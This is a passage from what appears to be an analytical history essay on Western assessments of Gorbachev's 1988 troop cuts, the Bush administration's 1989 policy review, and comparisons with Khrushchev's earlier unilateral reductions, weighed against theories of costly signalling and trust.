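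Gorbachev told them that he meant his proposals to make the new president's life easier. He had hoped for an American initiative in return. But he had just learned of an earthquake that had killed thousands of people in Armenia, and he cut his visit short. The lunch was a poor occasion for a considered response, so Bush's reply shows little about what he thought of the cuts.

The same day in Rome, Paul Nitze, an American arms-control envoy, told Italian ministers that he doubted talks on conventional forces would be easy or quick. Valerio Zanone, the defence minister, worried about keeping up support for military spending and complained that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat".

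The public reaction was far warmer. The New York Times compared the speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points of 1918, his plan for a lasting peace. Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general and former commander of NATO's forces, called the cuts the most significant step since the alliance was founded. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan read the speech as a statement of surrender in the ideological struggle. *The Gorbachev Challenge* (Isaacson, 1988), published in Time magazine, described a chance for Bush to regain the initiative by offering an American vision for ending the Cold War.

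The mood spread over the following months. In February and March 1989 the New York Times published a series of articles asking whether the Cold War was over, and concluded that it was. In April George Kennan, the diplomat who had first proposed containing the Soviet Union, told senators that the country was no longer a military threat to the United States. Benjamin Fischer writes in the CIA collection that polls in Europe found Gorbachev more popular than any Western leader of the twentieth century. He gives no figures, and people could admire Gorbachev and still distrust the Soviet military. But Western governments took the mood seriously. In March two White House officials, Robert Blackwill and Philip Zelikow, advised making West Germany the top priority of American policy in Europe. Kohl faced an election within two years, and a victory for the opposition Social Democrats would have endangered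 the plan to replace the Lance missiles.

### The case for waiting

Bush chose a more sceptical team than Reagan's. Two days after the inauguration in January 1989, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was "not over" and that Gorbachev seemed to be using a "peace offensive" to cause trouble within the Western alliance. A reader complained in a letter to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Scowcroft's remarks had delighted the American right. The reader thought Gorbachev simply believed that peace with the United States was in his country's interest.

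The phrase "peace offensive" could cover more than one view of Gorbachev. It also appears in a declassified White House memo held by the National Security Archive. The memo described Gorbachev as wanting to smooth over disputes that were draining his scarce political and economic resources, and recommended a steady pace that could lead to lasting progress.

Scowcroft based his main argument on détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. He later said that détente had persuaded Americans the threat had receded, which led to further defence cuts, and that the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan in 1979. According to the CIA collection, which quotes his memoir, he thought each earlier Soviet leader had eventually done something aggressive and so saved the West from wishful thinking. He considered Gorbachev "potentially more dangerous than his predecessors" because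 Gorbachev might never do so.

This argument could hold even if Gorbachev was telling the truth about the tanks. Scowcroft thought Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet economy so that the country could compete with the West again. Meanwhile, Western voters might refuse to pay for armies and missiles that their governments would struggle to replace later. The West would lose some time by waiting if Gorbachev was trustworthy, but it could lose much of its ability to defend itself if it relaxed too soon and he or a successor turned out to be hostile.

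The sceptics also had evidence from Soviet weapons programmes. American analysts estimated in April that Soviet arms purchases had grown 3 or 4% a year after inflation in Gorbachev's first four years, and that tank production in 1988 was the highest since the Second World War. In an estimate completed in December 1988, they had found no clear sign that he had changed plans for long-range nuclear forces. Moscow was also still sending arms to Nicaragua and to the government it had installed in Afghanistan.

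Fischer points out that Gorbachev's ideas would have taken years to affect major nuclear programmes, so the lack of change there was weak evidence against him. Tanks were a better early test. Scowcroft later wrote that the speech contained "little of military significance". That is hard to defend, because the promised withdrawal would have given NATO more warning of an attack.

Other members of the team had different worries. James Baker, the secretary of state, thought Gorbachev's strategy depended on splitting NATO. Robert Gates, Scowcroft's deputy, had been one of the leading sceptics at the CIA. Richard Cheney, the defence secretary, said on television that he guessed Gorbachev "ultimately would fail" to reform the Soviet economy. The administration quickly distanced itself from Cheney, but his view gave even people who trusted Gorbachev a reason for caution, because Gorbachev might not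 last.

Almost nothing a Soviet leader did could have reassured Scowcroft, because aggression would have confirmed his fears and restraint made Gorbachev seem more dangerous. But by his own later account he did have a test in mind. In the Atlantic Council's *Brent Scowcroft on the fall of the Berlin Wall*, he said the administration had wanted Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe and thought that would really mark the end of the Cold War. In a 1999 interview, *What We Sought in Eastern Europe* (2025), he recalled asking himself when Bush took office whether Gorbachev was "for real", or whether the old men of the Kremlin had been right to think he would not overturn their system.

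Outside the government, some analysts wanted NATO to say what evidence would satisfy it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, proposed a summit at which the allies would agree on criteria for measuring the military effect of the cuts, so that they could respond to the change in Soviet forces rather than to the mood the speech had created. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* found no persuasive evidence yet that Gorbachev had reduced military spending, but warned Washington and NATO not simply to "pocket the promised reductions" as a down payment on later talks.

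### The 1989 policy review

Bush told Congress on 9 February that prudence required the United States to try to understand the changes in the Soviet Union, review its own policies and "proceed with caution". He ordered the review on 15 February, the deadline for the last Soviet troops to leave Afghanistan. The review took longer than expected, partly because his advisers disagreed about whether to open talks with Gorbachev at once.

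Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow, argued for doing more. In one of three long cables that month, he wrote that the most important long-term goal was a Soviet political system with "effective structural constraints" on using force abroad. He also wanted a Soviet army suited mainly to defence. He thought Washington should encourage these changes because, for the first time in at least sixty years, Soviet leaders said they wanted them. According to The National Interest, Bush's advisers thought the cable sounded too much like Reagan and wanted something more specific. In an interview that spring, Reagan suggested that Bush was being too cautious.

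The review's first paper disappointed Scowcroft. According to World History Commons' *National Security Directive 23* (1989), it came from officials left over from the Reagan administration and was vague, with no new direction. He had his own staff, including his Soviet specialist, Condoleezza Rice, start again. In March he considered publicly calling for both superpowers to withdraw all their conventional forces from Europe. Blackwill talked him out of it, fearing it would weaken the American commitment to NATO. The proposal would have asked far more of Moscow than Gorbachev had offered, but Scowcroft was evidently willing to consider bold ideas as well as delay.

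The intelligence agencies were already revising their forecasts. In an estimate dated February 1989, which used information up to early March, they predicted the biggest changes in Soviet conventional forces since the early 1960s. They judged that 25 years of growth in the Soviet ground forces had ended and was highly unlikely to resume before 2000. The head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency partly disagreed. He recognised that the changes were significant, but he thought further large cuts in military spending were less likely than his colleagues did, and that the continuities in Soviet policy mattered as much as the changes for American defence planning.

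Most analysts thus expected Gorbachev to make the cuts, and about seven months passed before they could report that half the promised tanks had left Eastern Europe. They thought his main purpose was to move resources from defence to the civilian economy, so they could accept the offer as sincere without deciding whether Soviet aims had changed.

### The split in the April estimate

The agencies took up that question in the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Towards the West* (1989), a National Intelligence Estimate completed in April. They agreed that for the next five to seven years the Soviet Union would remain the West's main adversary, but that Gorbachev would probably stay in power, continue his reforms and reduce the military threat. The analysts disagreed about what would happen after that.

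| | Sceptical analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Why had Soviet policy changed? | Mainly to gain breathing space from the competition | Partly for tactical reasons, but also because Moscow was rethinking its interests and ideology |
| What evidence did they stress? | Earlier reforms had failed and earlier periods of détente had not lasted | Moscow had left Afghanistan and was tolerating power-sharing in Eastern Europe |
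| What did they expect in the long run? | A serious risk of renewed hostility once the economy improved | Lasting changes in Soviet behaviour |

The National Security Archive believes the sceptical view reflects Scowcroft's and Gates's thinking, and argues that Soviet documents have since proved the other analysts "precisely correct". The Soviet records show that Gorbachev wanted a lasting change in relations with the West. But they can't show what a richer Soviet Union would have done under another leader, because the country collapsed before that could happen.

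The analysts expected Gorbachev's policies to survive at least for a while if he died in office. If his rivals removed him, they thought a more orthodox successor would probably make no further significant unilateral cuts and would give more support to the armed forces. But they saw little chance that a new leadership would undo all his policies or begin a major military buildup, partly because any successor would face the same economic problems.

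They then listed three things to watch for over the next two or three years:

- Soviet acceptance of real liberalisation in Eastern Europe
- full implementation of the announced force reductions
- a substantial shift of defence industry to civilian production

In trust-game terms, the first of these was the most demanding test, because a greedy leadership would have wanted to keep the allied governments, which gave it territory, soldiers and a route to the west. Industrial conversion was a weaker test, because even a greedy leadership needed more consumer goods. The force reductions fell in between. For the longer term, the analysts thought the best guarantee was a more open society, with wider debate about defence, progress toward the rule of law and freedom to travel. A new leader would find such institutions harder to discard than his predecessor's promises.

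These tests gave the sceptics a way to change their minds, but Moscow had to act first, and the tests barely specified what Washington would do in return. According to the estimate, Gorbachev and his colleagues planned to continue "whether or not the West reciprocates". If so, Washington seemed to risk little by waiting, though the estimate also judged that the West had more influence over Soviet policy than ever before.

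### From the May speech to the September directive

Bush announced the result of the review at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. He said it was time to "move beyond containment" and bring the Soviet Union into the international community, but that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship because "promises are never enough". Fischer notes that the speech attracted little attention at the time.

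The same month, Gorbachev offered Baker a deal to eliminate short-range nuclear missiles as well as those the INF Treaty covered. Former officials from both sides discussed this offer at a 1996 Princeton conference, whose transcript Wohlforth published. The Soviet participants insisted that Gorbachev had not meant to divide NATO. The Americans had assumed that he had, since the allies were then arguing over whether to replace the Lance missiles. Both accounts could be honest, because the offer would have divided NATO whether or not it was sincere.

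At a NATO summit in Brussels on 29 May, Bush proposed limiting American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe to about 275,000 on each side, the kind of response Gorbachev had hoped for in December. The United States would withdraw roughly 30,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union about 300,000, some six times as many as Gorbachev had promised to remove from Eastern Europe. Bush also agreed to include combat aircraft and helicopters, which NATO had wanted to leave out of the first stage, and asked for a treaty within six to twelve months. The allies put off their decision on the Lance missiles.

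The proposal shows that the administration was willing to negotiate before deciding whether Soviet aims had changed. A treaty would limit Soviet forces whatever Gorbachev wanted, and his response to the proposal would be evidence of his aims. Moscow accepted the principle of equal limits on the two alliances' weapons that month.

Bush approved the formal statement of his policy, National Security Directive 23, on 22 September. It listed seven conditions for a new relationship, which appear in Teaching American History's *United States Relations with the Soviet Union (National Security Directive 23)* (1989). Moscow was to:

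1. deploy a smaller and much less threatening military force;
2. stop treating class conflict as a source of international tension, in practice as well as in words;
3. allow self-determination in Eastern Europe and renounce the "Brezhnev Doctrine", its claimed right to use force to keep communist governments in power;
4. rely less on military power elsewhere in the world and help to settle conflicts;
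5. help to stop the spread of ballistic missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons;
6. cooperate on drugs, terrorism and the environment;
7. establish democratic laws, political pluralism and a more market-based economy.

Bush wrote that the policy was "not designed to help a particular leader". He wanted changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only "at great cost, economically and politically". In September 1989 the unilateral cuts did not yet meet this standard, because many of the withdrawn tanks were in storage or with other units.

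The last condition went well beyond military reassurance. The Soviet Union could withdraw its armies and have no wish to attack anyone, yet still not qualify for a fully cooperative relationship if it remained a one-party state with a planned economy. The directive's defenders could answer that elections and independent institutions would make it harder for a future leader to return to the old policy, as Matlock had argued.

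The directive was also out of date. According to the editors' introduction to another edition of *United States Relations with the Soviet Union* (1989), officials had apparently drafted it as early as April. Poland already had a government led by a non-communist when Bush signed it, but he was still calling for freely contested elections in Eastern Europe and warning that a transformation of the Soviet Union "could take decades".

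### The Berlin Wall and Malta

In October the intelligence agencies reported that the Soviet withdrawal was genuine. Events in Eastern Europe soon overtook this important finding. East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November, and the Soviet divisions stationed nearby stayed in their barracks. Moscow let its most important ally give way about seven months after American analysts made liberalisation one of their tests.

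Bush and Gorbachev met off Malta on 2 and 3 December, almost a year after the United Nations speech. Bush later wrote that the meeting had made him confident Gorbachev was "sincere in his efforts to match his words with actions". Scowcroft called it a "good start". In Wohlforth's book, the political scientists Derek Chollet and James Goldgeier say it was also at Malta that the Bush team concluded the Cold War was over.

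Bush's recollection dates his change of mind fairly well, but it does not show that the tank cuts caused it. By the time he reached Malta, he had seen the withdrawal confirmed, the Wall open and communist governments fall without Soviet intervention. Bush, by then president, also spent two days there talking to Gorbachev.

The administration was still unsure how long Gorbachev would last. In September 1989 the CIA's Soviet analysts had warned that his reforms rested partly on wishful thinking and that unrest would probably grow. According to Gates, the intelligence agencies' pessimism led the White House to set up a secret group under Rice to plan for a Soviet collapse. In November the agencies jointly judged that the turmoil would be manageable without a crackdown severe enough to end reform. The CIA dissented, seeing a "significant chance" that Gorbachev would progressively lose control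 of events.

The fear that Gorbachev would fail had supported the case for waiting in the spring, but by the end of the year it had become a reason to move quickly. According to Fischer, the administration now wanted to sign as many agreements as possible while he was in office, in a form that would survive him. The administration still thought he might fall, but it now believed he was offering concessions that a successor might refuse.

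### The argument over a lost year

The National Security Archive argues that Bush's caution "lost at least a year of dramatic arms reductions". It points to two nuclear measures. START, a treaty to halve long-range nuclear weapons, was under negotiation when he took office, but he did not sign it until July 1991. He waited until that autumn to order the withdrawal of many short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev reciprocated almost at once. The Archive also argues that by the time of Malta, Gorbachev was losing the ability to deliver what he had offered in 1988.

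Some people close to the events made the same charge. Matlock called his chapter on the early Bush administration "Washington Fumbles", and Chernyaev called one of his "The Lost Year". In February 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Team Talks Cold War Tactics as Gorbachev Tries a New Contest* was already warning that the chance to end the Cold War might disappear if Gorbachev failed, and it urged Washington to help him survive.

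The National Interest quotes the main reply, from Robert Zoellick, one of Baker's closest advisers. He said officials in 1989 were at a great disadvantage compared with later scholars because "we could not be sure that the Cold War was in fact ending". The April estimate supports him, since it shows that Bush's own analysts disagreed about Gorbachev's long-term aims. Bush also could not read the Politburo minutes.

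Some of the delay had little to do with trust. Bush and his advisers thought NATO needed nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet army outnumbered it in Europe, so they would have opposed some of the deeper nuclear cuts even if they had been certain Gorbachev was sincere. The US Navy objected to inspections of its submarines. Reagan had trusted Gorbachev more than Bush did, but still failed to finish START in 1988. In April 1989 analysts expected Moscow to keep linking START to limits on missile defence, though less rigidly than before. The Soviet documents are good evidence that Gorbachev wanted a quick agreement, but they don't show that the two sides could have settled all these disputes in 1989.

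The charge is weaker for conventional forces, which were the subject of the 1988 speech. Talks between the alliances opened in March 1989 and produced the CFE Treaty in about 20 months, which was quick compared with the earlier talks in Vienna. Moving faster also carried some risk. Scowcroft told the Atlantic Council he had worried that huge crowds cheering Bush on his visit to Poland in the summer of 1989 might alarm Moscow into a crackdown, so he argued against big public events.

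The Archive's case is strongest on short-range nuclear weapons. Bush withdrew many of them in 1991 without waiting for a treaty, so he could in principle have done so sooner. But in early 1989 thousands of Soviet tanks still stood across the German border from these weapons. By late 1991 Germany was united, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union was close to collapse. Bush could perhaps have made a smaller gesture in 1989, but the full 1991 withdrawal would have been much riskier then.

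### The London Declaration

NATO's governments took longer than Bush to agree on a new position. On 6 July 1990, nineteen months after the United Nations speech, their leaders issued the London Declaration. They proposed that the two alliances formally declare themselves "no longer adversaries", and invited Gorbachev to address NATO. They also said they would rely less on nuclear weapons, making them a last resort, and move away from defending Germany with large forces close to its eastern border.

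It is hard to tell how much a new view of Soviet intentions influenced this declaration. In April the US intelligence agencies had judged that the Warsaw Pact was "essentially dead" as a military alliance, so NATO's leaders could stop treating it as an adversary whatever Moscow intended.

They also had a diplomatic purpose. Bush and Kohl wanted a united Germany in NATO, and Gorbachev was facing critics of his foreign policy at a Communist Party congress that week. A friendlier NATO made it easier for him to defend a concession. About ten days after the declaration, he met Kohl in the Caucasus and dropped his remaining conditions on German membership, which reportedly stunned Kohl.

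## Case comparisons: what changed Western minds

Gorbachev took so many steps at once between 1987 and 1990 that timing alone can't show which of them persuaded Western leaders. Two earlier Soviet troop cuts are useful comparisons because they came without inspected treaties or political freedoms at home. Nikita Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million people in May 1956 and another in January 1960, each more than twice as large as Gorbachev's. If a large enough cut could reassure a rival by itself, these should have reassured Washington.

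### How Washington explained away the 1956 cut

In April 1956 Khrushchev told Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, that Moscow would cut its forces unilaterally, including some in Germany, to show that it did not want war. Bowen's study of Soviet signals, which covers both of Khrushchev's cuts and Gorbachev's, also describes Khrushchev's conversation that month with Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser. When Stassen doubted that Soviet generals would accept a cut of a million men, Khrushchev told him that the government "would handle its generals".

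American officials found several explanations for the cut that did not require good intentions:

- Eisenhower thought Moscow was copying the United States, which had been shrinking its own army and relying more on nuclear weapons.
- John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet economy needed the men in factories and on farms. He also suspected Khrushchev of trying to weaken support for West German rearmament.
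- Intelligence analysts expected a smaller Soviet army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield.

They also lacked a baseline. Moscow had announced a cut of 640,000 troops in August 1955, but Stassen complained that it had never given detailed figures for its forces. Washington couldn't tell whether Khrushchev was making new cuts or finishing the demobilisation from the Second World War.

Dulles also objected that a country could easily reverse a cut in manpower. In May 1957 he told American ambassadors that a state that kept its weapons could train men, send them home, and later expand an army of two and a half million to ten million. A cut in tanks answers this objection better than a cut in soldiers, but only if the army destroys them.

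Some of the sceptics' suspicions were correct. Khrushchev did want labour and money for the civilian economy, and he once said that unilateral cuts would make it hard for Western governments to defend NATO to their own publics. These motives made the cut weaker evidence of good intentions. But American officials had also left Moscow few ways to reassure them, because they treated the size of the Soviet army as a threat and then expected a smaller army to be more capable.

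Soviet leaders kept trying to reassure Washington. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet prime minister, sent Eisenhower details of the cut in May and wrote again in June and September. In June the chief of staff of the US Air Force visited Moscow, where Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, told him that the cut was meant to build confidence and remove fear. Eisenhower replied to Bulganin in August that the Soviet Union was beginning the kind of reductions the United States had started after the war, and that he doubted they would do much to end the two countries' fear of each other.

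In November Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, which convinced Eisenhower's officials that Moscow would not give up Eastern Europe. The officials had already dismissed the troop cut in May and August, so the invasion didn't cause the dismissal, but it made the cut harder to reconsider. When Khrushchev announced a further cut of 300,000 troops in January 1958, including 41,000 from East Germany, the State Department suggested that Moscow might have sent extra troops there earlier and was now taking credit for bringing them home.

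### Why a cut that Washington believed changed so little

The January 1960 cut would have removed about a third of the Soviet armed forces, compared with 9% in 1988. It included 250,000 officers. Khrushchev had barely consulted the military, and the officers were discontented enough that he strengthened the Communist Party's political supervision of the army.

This time Washington accepted that the cut was real. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council that it would leave 2.42 million people in the Soviet forces, fewer than the minimum of 2.5 million that a recent American study had recommended for the United States. Dulles thought Khrushchev was relying on missiles as a shield behind which communism could compete with the West, and seemed to have ruled out general war as a deliberate policy. Over the following year, American intelligence saw the Soviet army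 shrink from 175 divisions to about 140, at least half of them below full strength.

The 1960 cut may have been hard to dispute because Khrushchev gave figures for the total size of the armed forces, which Stassen had complained of lacking in 1956. Bowen argues instead that the cut was too large and too public for anyone to dispute, but this is less likely because the 1956 cut was just as large and also publicly announced. Soviet documents later showed that Khrushchev's figure for 1955 was almost a million too high, so he had exaggerated how far the army had already shrunk. American analysts still largely accepted his numbers and could now say how large the forces would be after the new cut.

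Eisenhower's officials still did not change their view of Soviet aims, for three main reasons.

The most important factor was missiles. Khrushchev openly intended them to replace soldiers, and in December 1959 he created a separate missile force as the leading branch of the Soviet military. It had only four working intercontinental missiles, but American analysts expected it to have 140 to 200 by 1961. As American officials worried more about missiles, they worried less about the Soviet army, which was the force Khrushchev was cutting. Some Europeans still feared that army. The Italian prime minister told Eisenhower in September 1959 that nuclear disarmament alone would leave Europe at the mercy of Soviet conventional forces.

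Another reason was the dispute over Berlin, which the troop cut did nothing to resolve. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave the western part of the city, which lay deep inside East Germany. He let the deadline pass but did not drop the demand. In April 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, wrote that he saw no fundamental change in the threat to Berlin.

Finally, Moscow would not accept the kind of inspection Washington wanted. Eisenhower said Khrushchev was telling the truth "here and there", but there might be one lie among twelve truths. Eisenhower approved another U-2 spy flight to learn more about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union shot the plane down in May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

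So a large sacrifice was not enough to reassure the United States. This does limited damage to costly-signal theory, because the theory depends on how much a greedy state would lose by the act. A greedy leader who thought missiles had made large armies obsolete could have made the 1960 cut without giving up much he wanted. Gorbachev's cut was smaller but harder to explain in this way. He took tanks from the front line, where a greedy leader would have had most use for them, and did not present a new weapon as their replacement. The Soviet Union had also accepted American inspectors under the INF Treaty a year earlier.

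### Did the leader's own political risk make the difference?

Bowen attributes the difference to the risk a leader takes with his own position. An autocrat can often make the population bear the losses from a failed gesture, so a rival may discount even heavy losses to the state.

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev met in Vienna in 1979 to sign the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. At the summit, Carter asked for a promise that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko began to say that Moscow had already dealt with the matter, but Brezhnev cut him off and agreed. In Bowen's account, this showed Carter that Brezhnev was personally committed and would overrule dissent.

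Bowen tested the theory on nine Soviet signals to the United States, in three groups.

| Kind of signal | Washington read it incorrectly | Washington read it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control | Disarmament proposal of May 1955 | SALT I (1972), SALT II (1979) |
| Troop cuts | 1956 | 1960, 1988 |
| Easing disputes | Austrian State Treaty (1955), which ended the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria; Basic Principles Agreement (1972), on how the superpowers should behave | Helsinki Accords (1975), which included promises on human rights |

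"Correctly" here means that American policymakers believed the signal was a genuine attempt to show defensive aims. In 1956, according to Bowen, they misread the signal because they thought weakness had forced Khrushchev to make the cut. They read the 1960 and 1988 signals correctly because they saw a Soviet leader confronting his own military. But neither of the later cuts changed Washington's overall assessment of Soviet intentions.

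It seems odd to believe that a leader honestly wants to show that his aims are defensive without also believing that they are. The distinction makes some sense for 1988, because an American official could trust Gorbachev but not his colleagues or successors. It makes less sense for 1960, when Eisenhower and Gates distrusted Khrushchev himself, though they accepted that the cut was real and that he had understandable reasons for making it.

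The 1988 coding is also debatable. In January 1989 Scowcroft spoke of a "peace offensive", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the cuts were a genuine attempt at reassurance. The coding fits Reagan and many intelligence analysts better.

American officials also held similar views of Soviet weakness in both periods. John Foster Dulles thought the economy had forced Khrushchev to cut, and in 1989 some analysts thought Gorbachev wanted breathing space from the competition with the West. Bowen notes the resemblance but codes the 1956 signal as misread and the 1988 one as understood. A leader in economic trouble may have to confront his generals to get money from them, so an observer can treat that confrontation as evidence of either courage or desperation.

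The date of each signal may explain its coding nearly as well as political risk does. Three of the four misread signals date from 1955 and 1956, and Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles judged all three. The American discussions from January 1960 that Bowen quotes are mostly about missiles and the Soviet economy, with little about the risk Khrushchev was running.

Bowen also overstates the size of the 1988 cut. The study puts the number of troops due to leave Eastern Europe at 240,000, but Gorbachev had promised to withdraw 50,000. It also calls the cuts larger than the most extreme Western proposals, which was not true of tanks, since NATO wanted the Warsaw Pact to give up about 25,000 and Gorbachev offered 10,000.

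Still, the 1988 case supports the worry that a leader can take too much political risk as well as too little. By 1989, Bowen writes, American officials feared that Gorbachev had gone too far and that hard-liners would remove him. In April the CIA warned that crises in the Soviet Union could lead to temporary reversals on particular issues. Bowen's theory does not establish how much risk is enough, or how a leader could tell in advance.

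### Rival explanations and their timing

Scholars have offered at least six explanations of how far Western views of Moscow changed and why. The explanations imply different dates for the change, so the record of who believed what and when is a rough test of them.

| Explanation | When Western minds should have changed |
|---|---|
| Accumulated costly signals | Step by step, after each costly Soviet act |
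| GRIT | Over a series of exchanges, as Washington answered Soviet steps with its own |
| Selective attention | At different times for political leaders and intelligence agencies |
| Personal contact | After meetings with Gorbachev, and afresh for each new Western leader |
| Domestic liberalisation | After reforms inside the Soviet Union, even before military concessions |
| Lasting mistrust | Never by much, with American policy following Soviet power instead |

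Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser attribute the change to costly signals. Kydd applied his model to Gorbachev in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, and in his later book he treated the INF Treaty as the first important signal. Both scholars see the December 1988 speech as a turning point. The overall trend fits this explanation, since Western trust grew as Soviet concessions accumulated. The pause in early 1989 is harder to explain this way, because the White House became more cautious just after the most striking military concession so far. The change of president can explain the pause if Bush and his advisers started with less trust than Reagan had. But Bush had been vice-president throughout the INF negotiations, so he already had information about the earlier signals.

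Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's policy followed the logic of GRIT, Osgood's plan for unilateral steps that invite a response. In a 1994 article, Richard Bitzinger asked whether arms control had succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them. His doubt is reasonable. Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing from August 1985 until early 1987, but the United States never joined him. The INF Treaty was negotiated and imposed inspections and obligations on both sides. Even Bush's response to the 1988 cuts, in May 1989, was to propose a treaty. The clearest exchange of unilateral steps came in the autumn of 1991, when Bush moved first and Gorbachev followed, but by then the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

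Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that because attention is limited, leaders and intelligence agencies focus on different evidence. Political leaders give most weight to vivid evidence, such as their own impressions of a rival, and to evidence that fits what they already believe. Intelligence agencies concentrate on what they are organised to count, mainly weapons. This helps explain why Reagan's view of Gorbachev changed in 1987, after several meetings, while the agencies were still describing hostile aims. It also fits autumn 1989, when analysts confirmed the withdrawal by tracking tanks and regiments while Bush was waiting to meet Gorbachev at Malta. However, most analysts had accepted the offer as sincere by March 1989, before any tanks had left Hungary, reasoning from the Soviet economy as well as from weapons.

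Nicholas Wheeler puts personal relationships first. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that the INF Treaty needed Gorbachev to trust Reagan, though trust alone would not have produced it. It traces that trust to their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, where the two leaders pledged that neither side would seek military superiority. Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the arms race was continuing as before but that international relations had reached a turning point. The chapter also distinguishes trust in a leader's good intentions from trust in his capacity to deliver. During 1989, Bush's government came to trust Gorbachev's intentions but was losing trust in his capacity to deliver.

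Forsberg notes that trust in individuals is often easier to develop than trust in collectives. Such trust may rest on feeling as much as on calculation. But the INF study is mainly about what Gorbachev thought of Reagan, so it explains Soviet willingness to take risks better than it explains Western belief. Bush is a harder case for the theory, because lunch with Gorbachev on Governors Island did not win him over, and the Berlin Wall was already open by the time they met at Malta. Bowen says that Bush began to reassess Soviet intentions at Malta, but also finds no evidence that meeting Gorbachev independently affected how Bush judged the cuts.

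Mark Haas argues that American leaders responded above all to change inside the Soviet Union. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue more generally that leaders' domestic choices can shape their international reputations, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. The timing fits Haas's argument in the case of Reagan and his secretary of state, Shultz, because major domestic changes came before the United Nations speech. In December 1986 Gorbachev released Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the best-known Soviet dissident, from internal exile. Shultz later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. In the summer of 1988 a Communist Party conference approved contested elections and more independent courts, and in September Gorbachev removed several conservatives from senior posts. A senior CIA analyst recalled that until these changes, sceptics could still argue that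 the country would drift back to Brezhnev's system.

Gorbachev's liberal reforms may have mattered mainly as evidence of compatible aims. In May 1961 army officers overthrew South Korea's elected government. Washington at first withheld recognition, partly because the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, had past Communist ties. By October the American ambassador was reporting favourably on the new government's energy and its measures against communist subversion, and President Kennedy received Park later that year, so Park had reassured the United States by authoritarian means. But domestic reform can't fully explain the American response to Gorbachev, since Bush's advisers had seen all the reforms of 1986–88 and were still sceptical in early 1989.

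Sebastian Rosato argues in *The End of the Cold War* that the United States and the Soviet Union remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions through the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the announcement of the conventional cuts. Neither came close to trusting the other in the final two years, so he rejects the idea that mutual trust ended the Cold War. In his account, the United States kept competing, and the Soviet Union stopped because it could no longer afford to.

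The caution of Bush's policy review supports him, and the London Declaration is weak evidence against him, since the Warsaw Pact had by then stopped working as an alliance. But some of the disagreement is about what counts as trust. If trust means near-certainty about another state's intentions, few governments ever trust each other, and American officials could become considerably more confident in Gorbachev while remaining well short of that standard. Bush's statement after Malta that he thought Gorbachev was sincere is hard to explain if American views had not changed at all.

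None of the six explanations works equally well for everyone. Domestic reform and personal meetings fit the timing of Reagan's and Shultz's changes of mind, while observed changes in Soviet forces mattered more to the intelligence agencies. Selective attention comes closest to covering both groups, but partly because it allows different people to change their minds at different times for different reasons. Rosato's account is strongest on American policy, which continued to guard against a Soviet threat after some leaders had decided that Gorbachev was sincere.

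### How much the 1988 cuts contributed

Crediting whatever happened just before a leader changed his mind can mislead, as a small calculation shows. The calculation assumes that a security-seeking Soviet Union was three times as likely as a greedy one to take each of four steps: signing the INF Treaty, leaving Afghanistan, withdrawing tanks from Eastern Europe, and letting the communist governments there fall. This ratio is invented, and it makes each step equally strong evidence. One Western official initially puts the chance that Moscow is security-seeking at 0.20, and another puts it at 0.02.

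| After this step | Official who starts at 0.20 | Official who starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Afghanistan | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Tank cuts | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The more trusting official passes 0.5 before Gorbachev has withdrawn any tanks from Eastern Europe. The sceptic passes it only when the communist governments fall, and would probably say that their fall changed his mind. But the tank cuts mattered just as much to him, even though he was still a sceptic after them. If any one of the four steps had not happened, and he had learned nothing from its absence, he would have ended at 0.36. Thatcher and Scowcroft differed in much this way in the winter of 1988–89.

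Leaving Afghanistan was probably the weakest evidence of the four steps, since a greedy state might also abandon a long and costly war. The less sceptical American analysts still gave it weight.

The INF Treaty was stronger evidence, partly because it allowed each side's inspectors to live on the other's territory. Wheeler and colleagues write that Reagan's officials had assumed in the early 1980s that apparent Soviet compliance with treaties concealed cheating. On that assumption, good behaviour could not build trust, because a hostile Soviet Union would behave just as well in public. Inspectors made cheating harder to hide. But the treaty left Soviet tanks in place and made them look more dangerous to some people in NATO.

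The 1988 cuts addressed that problem directly. They most clearly changed American forecasts of Soviet strength and warning time, because those forecasts concerned the same forces Gorbachev had promised to reduce. There is much less evidence that the cuts changed top officials' views of Soviet aims. In his September directive, Bush still asked Moscow to prove itself, although about half the promised tanks had left Eastern Europe.

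Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe was probably the strongest evidence about Moscow's aims. A greedy leadership would have wanted to keep its allies, their armies and the route to the West. American analysts had named liberalisation there as a test in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, so they did not invent the reason afterwards. Bush changed his mind within weeks of the Wall opening.

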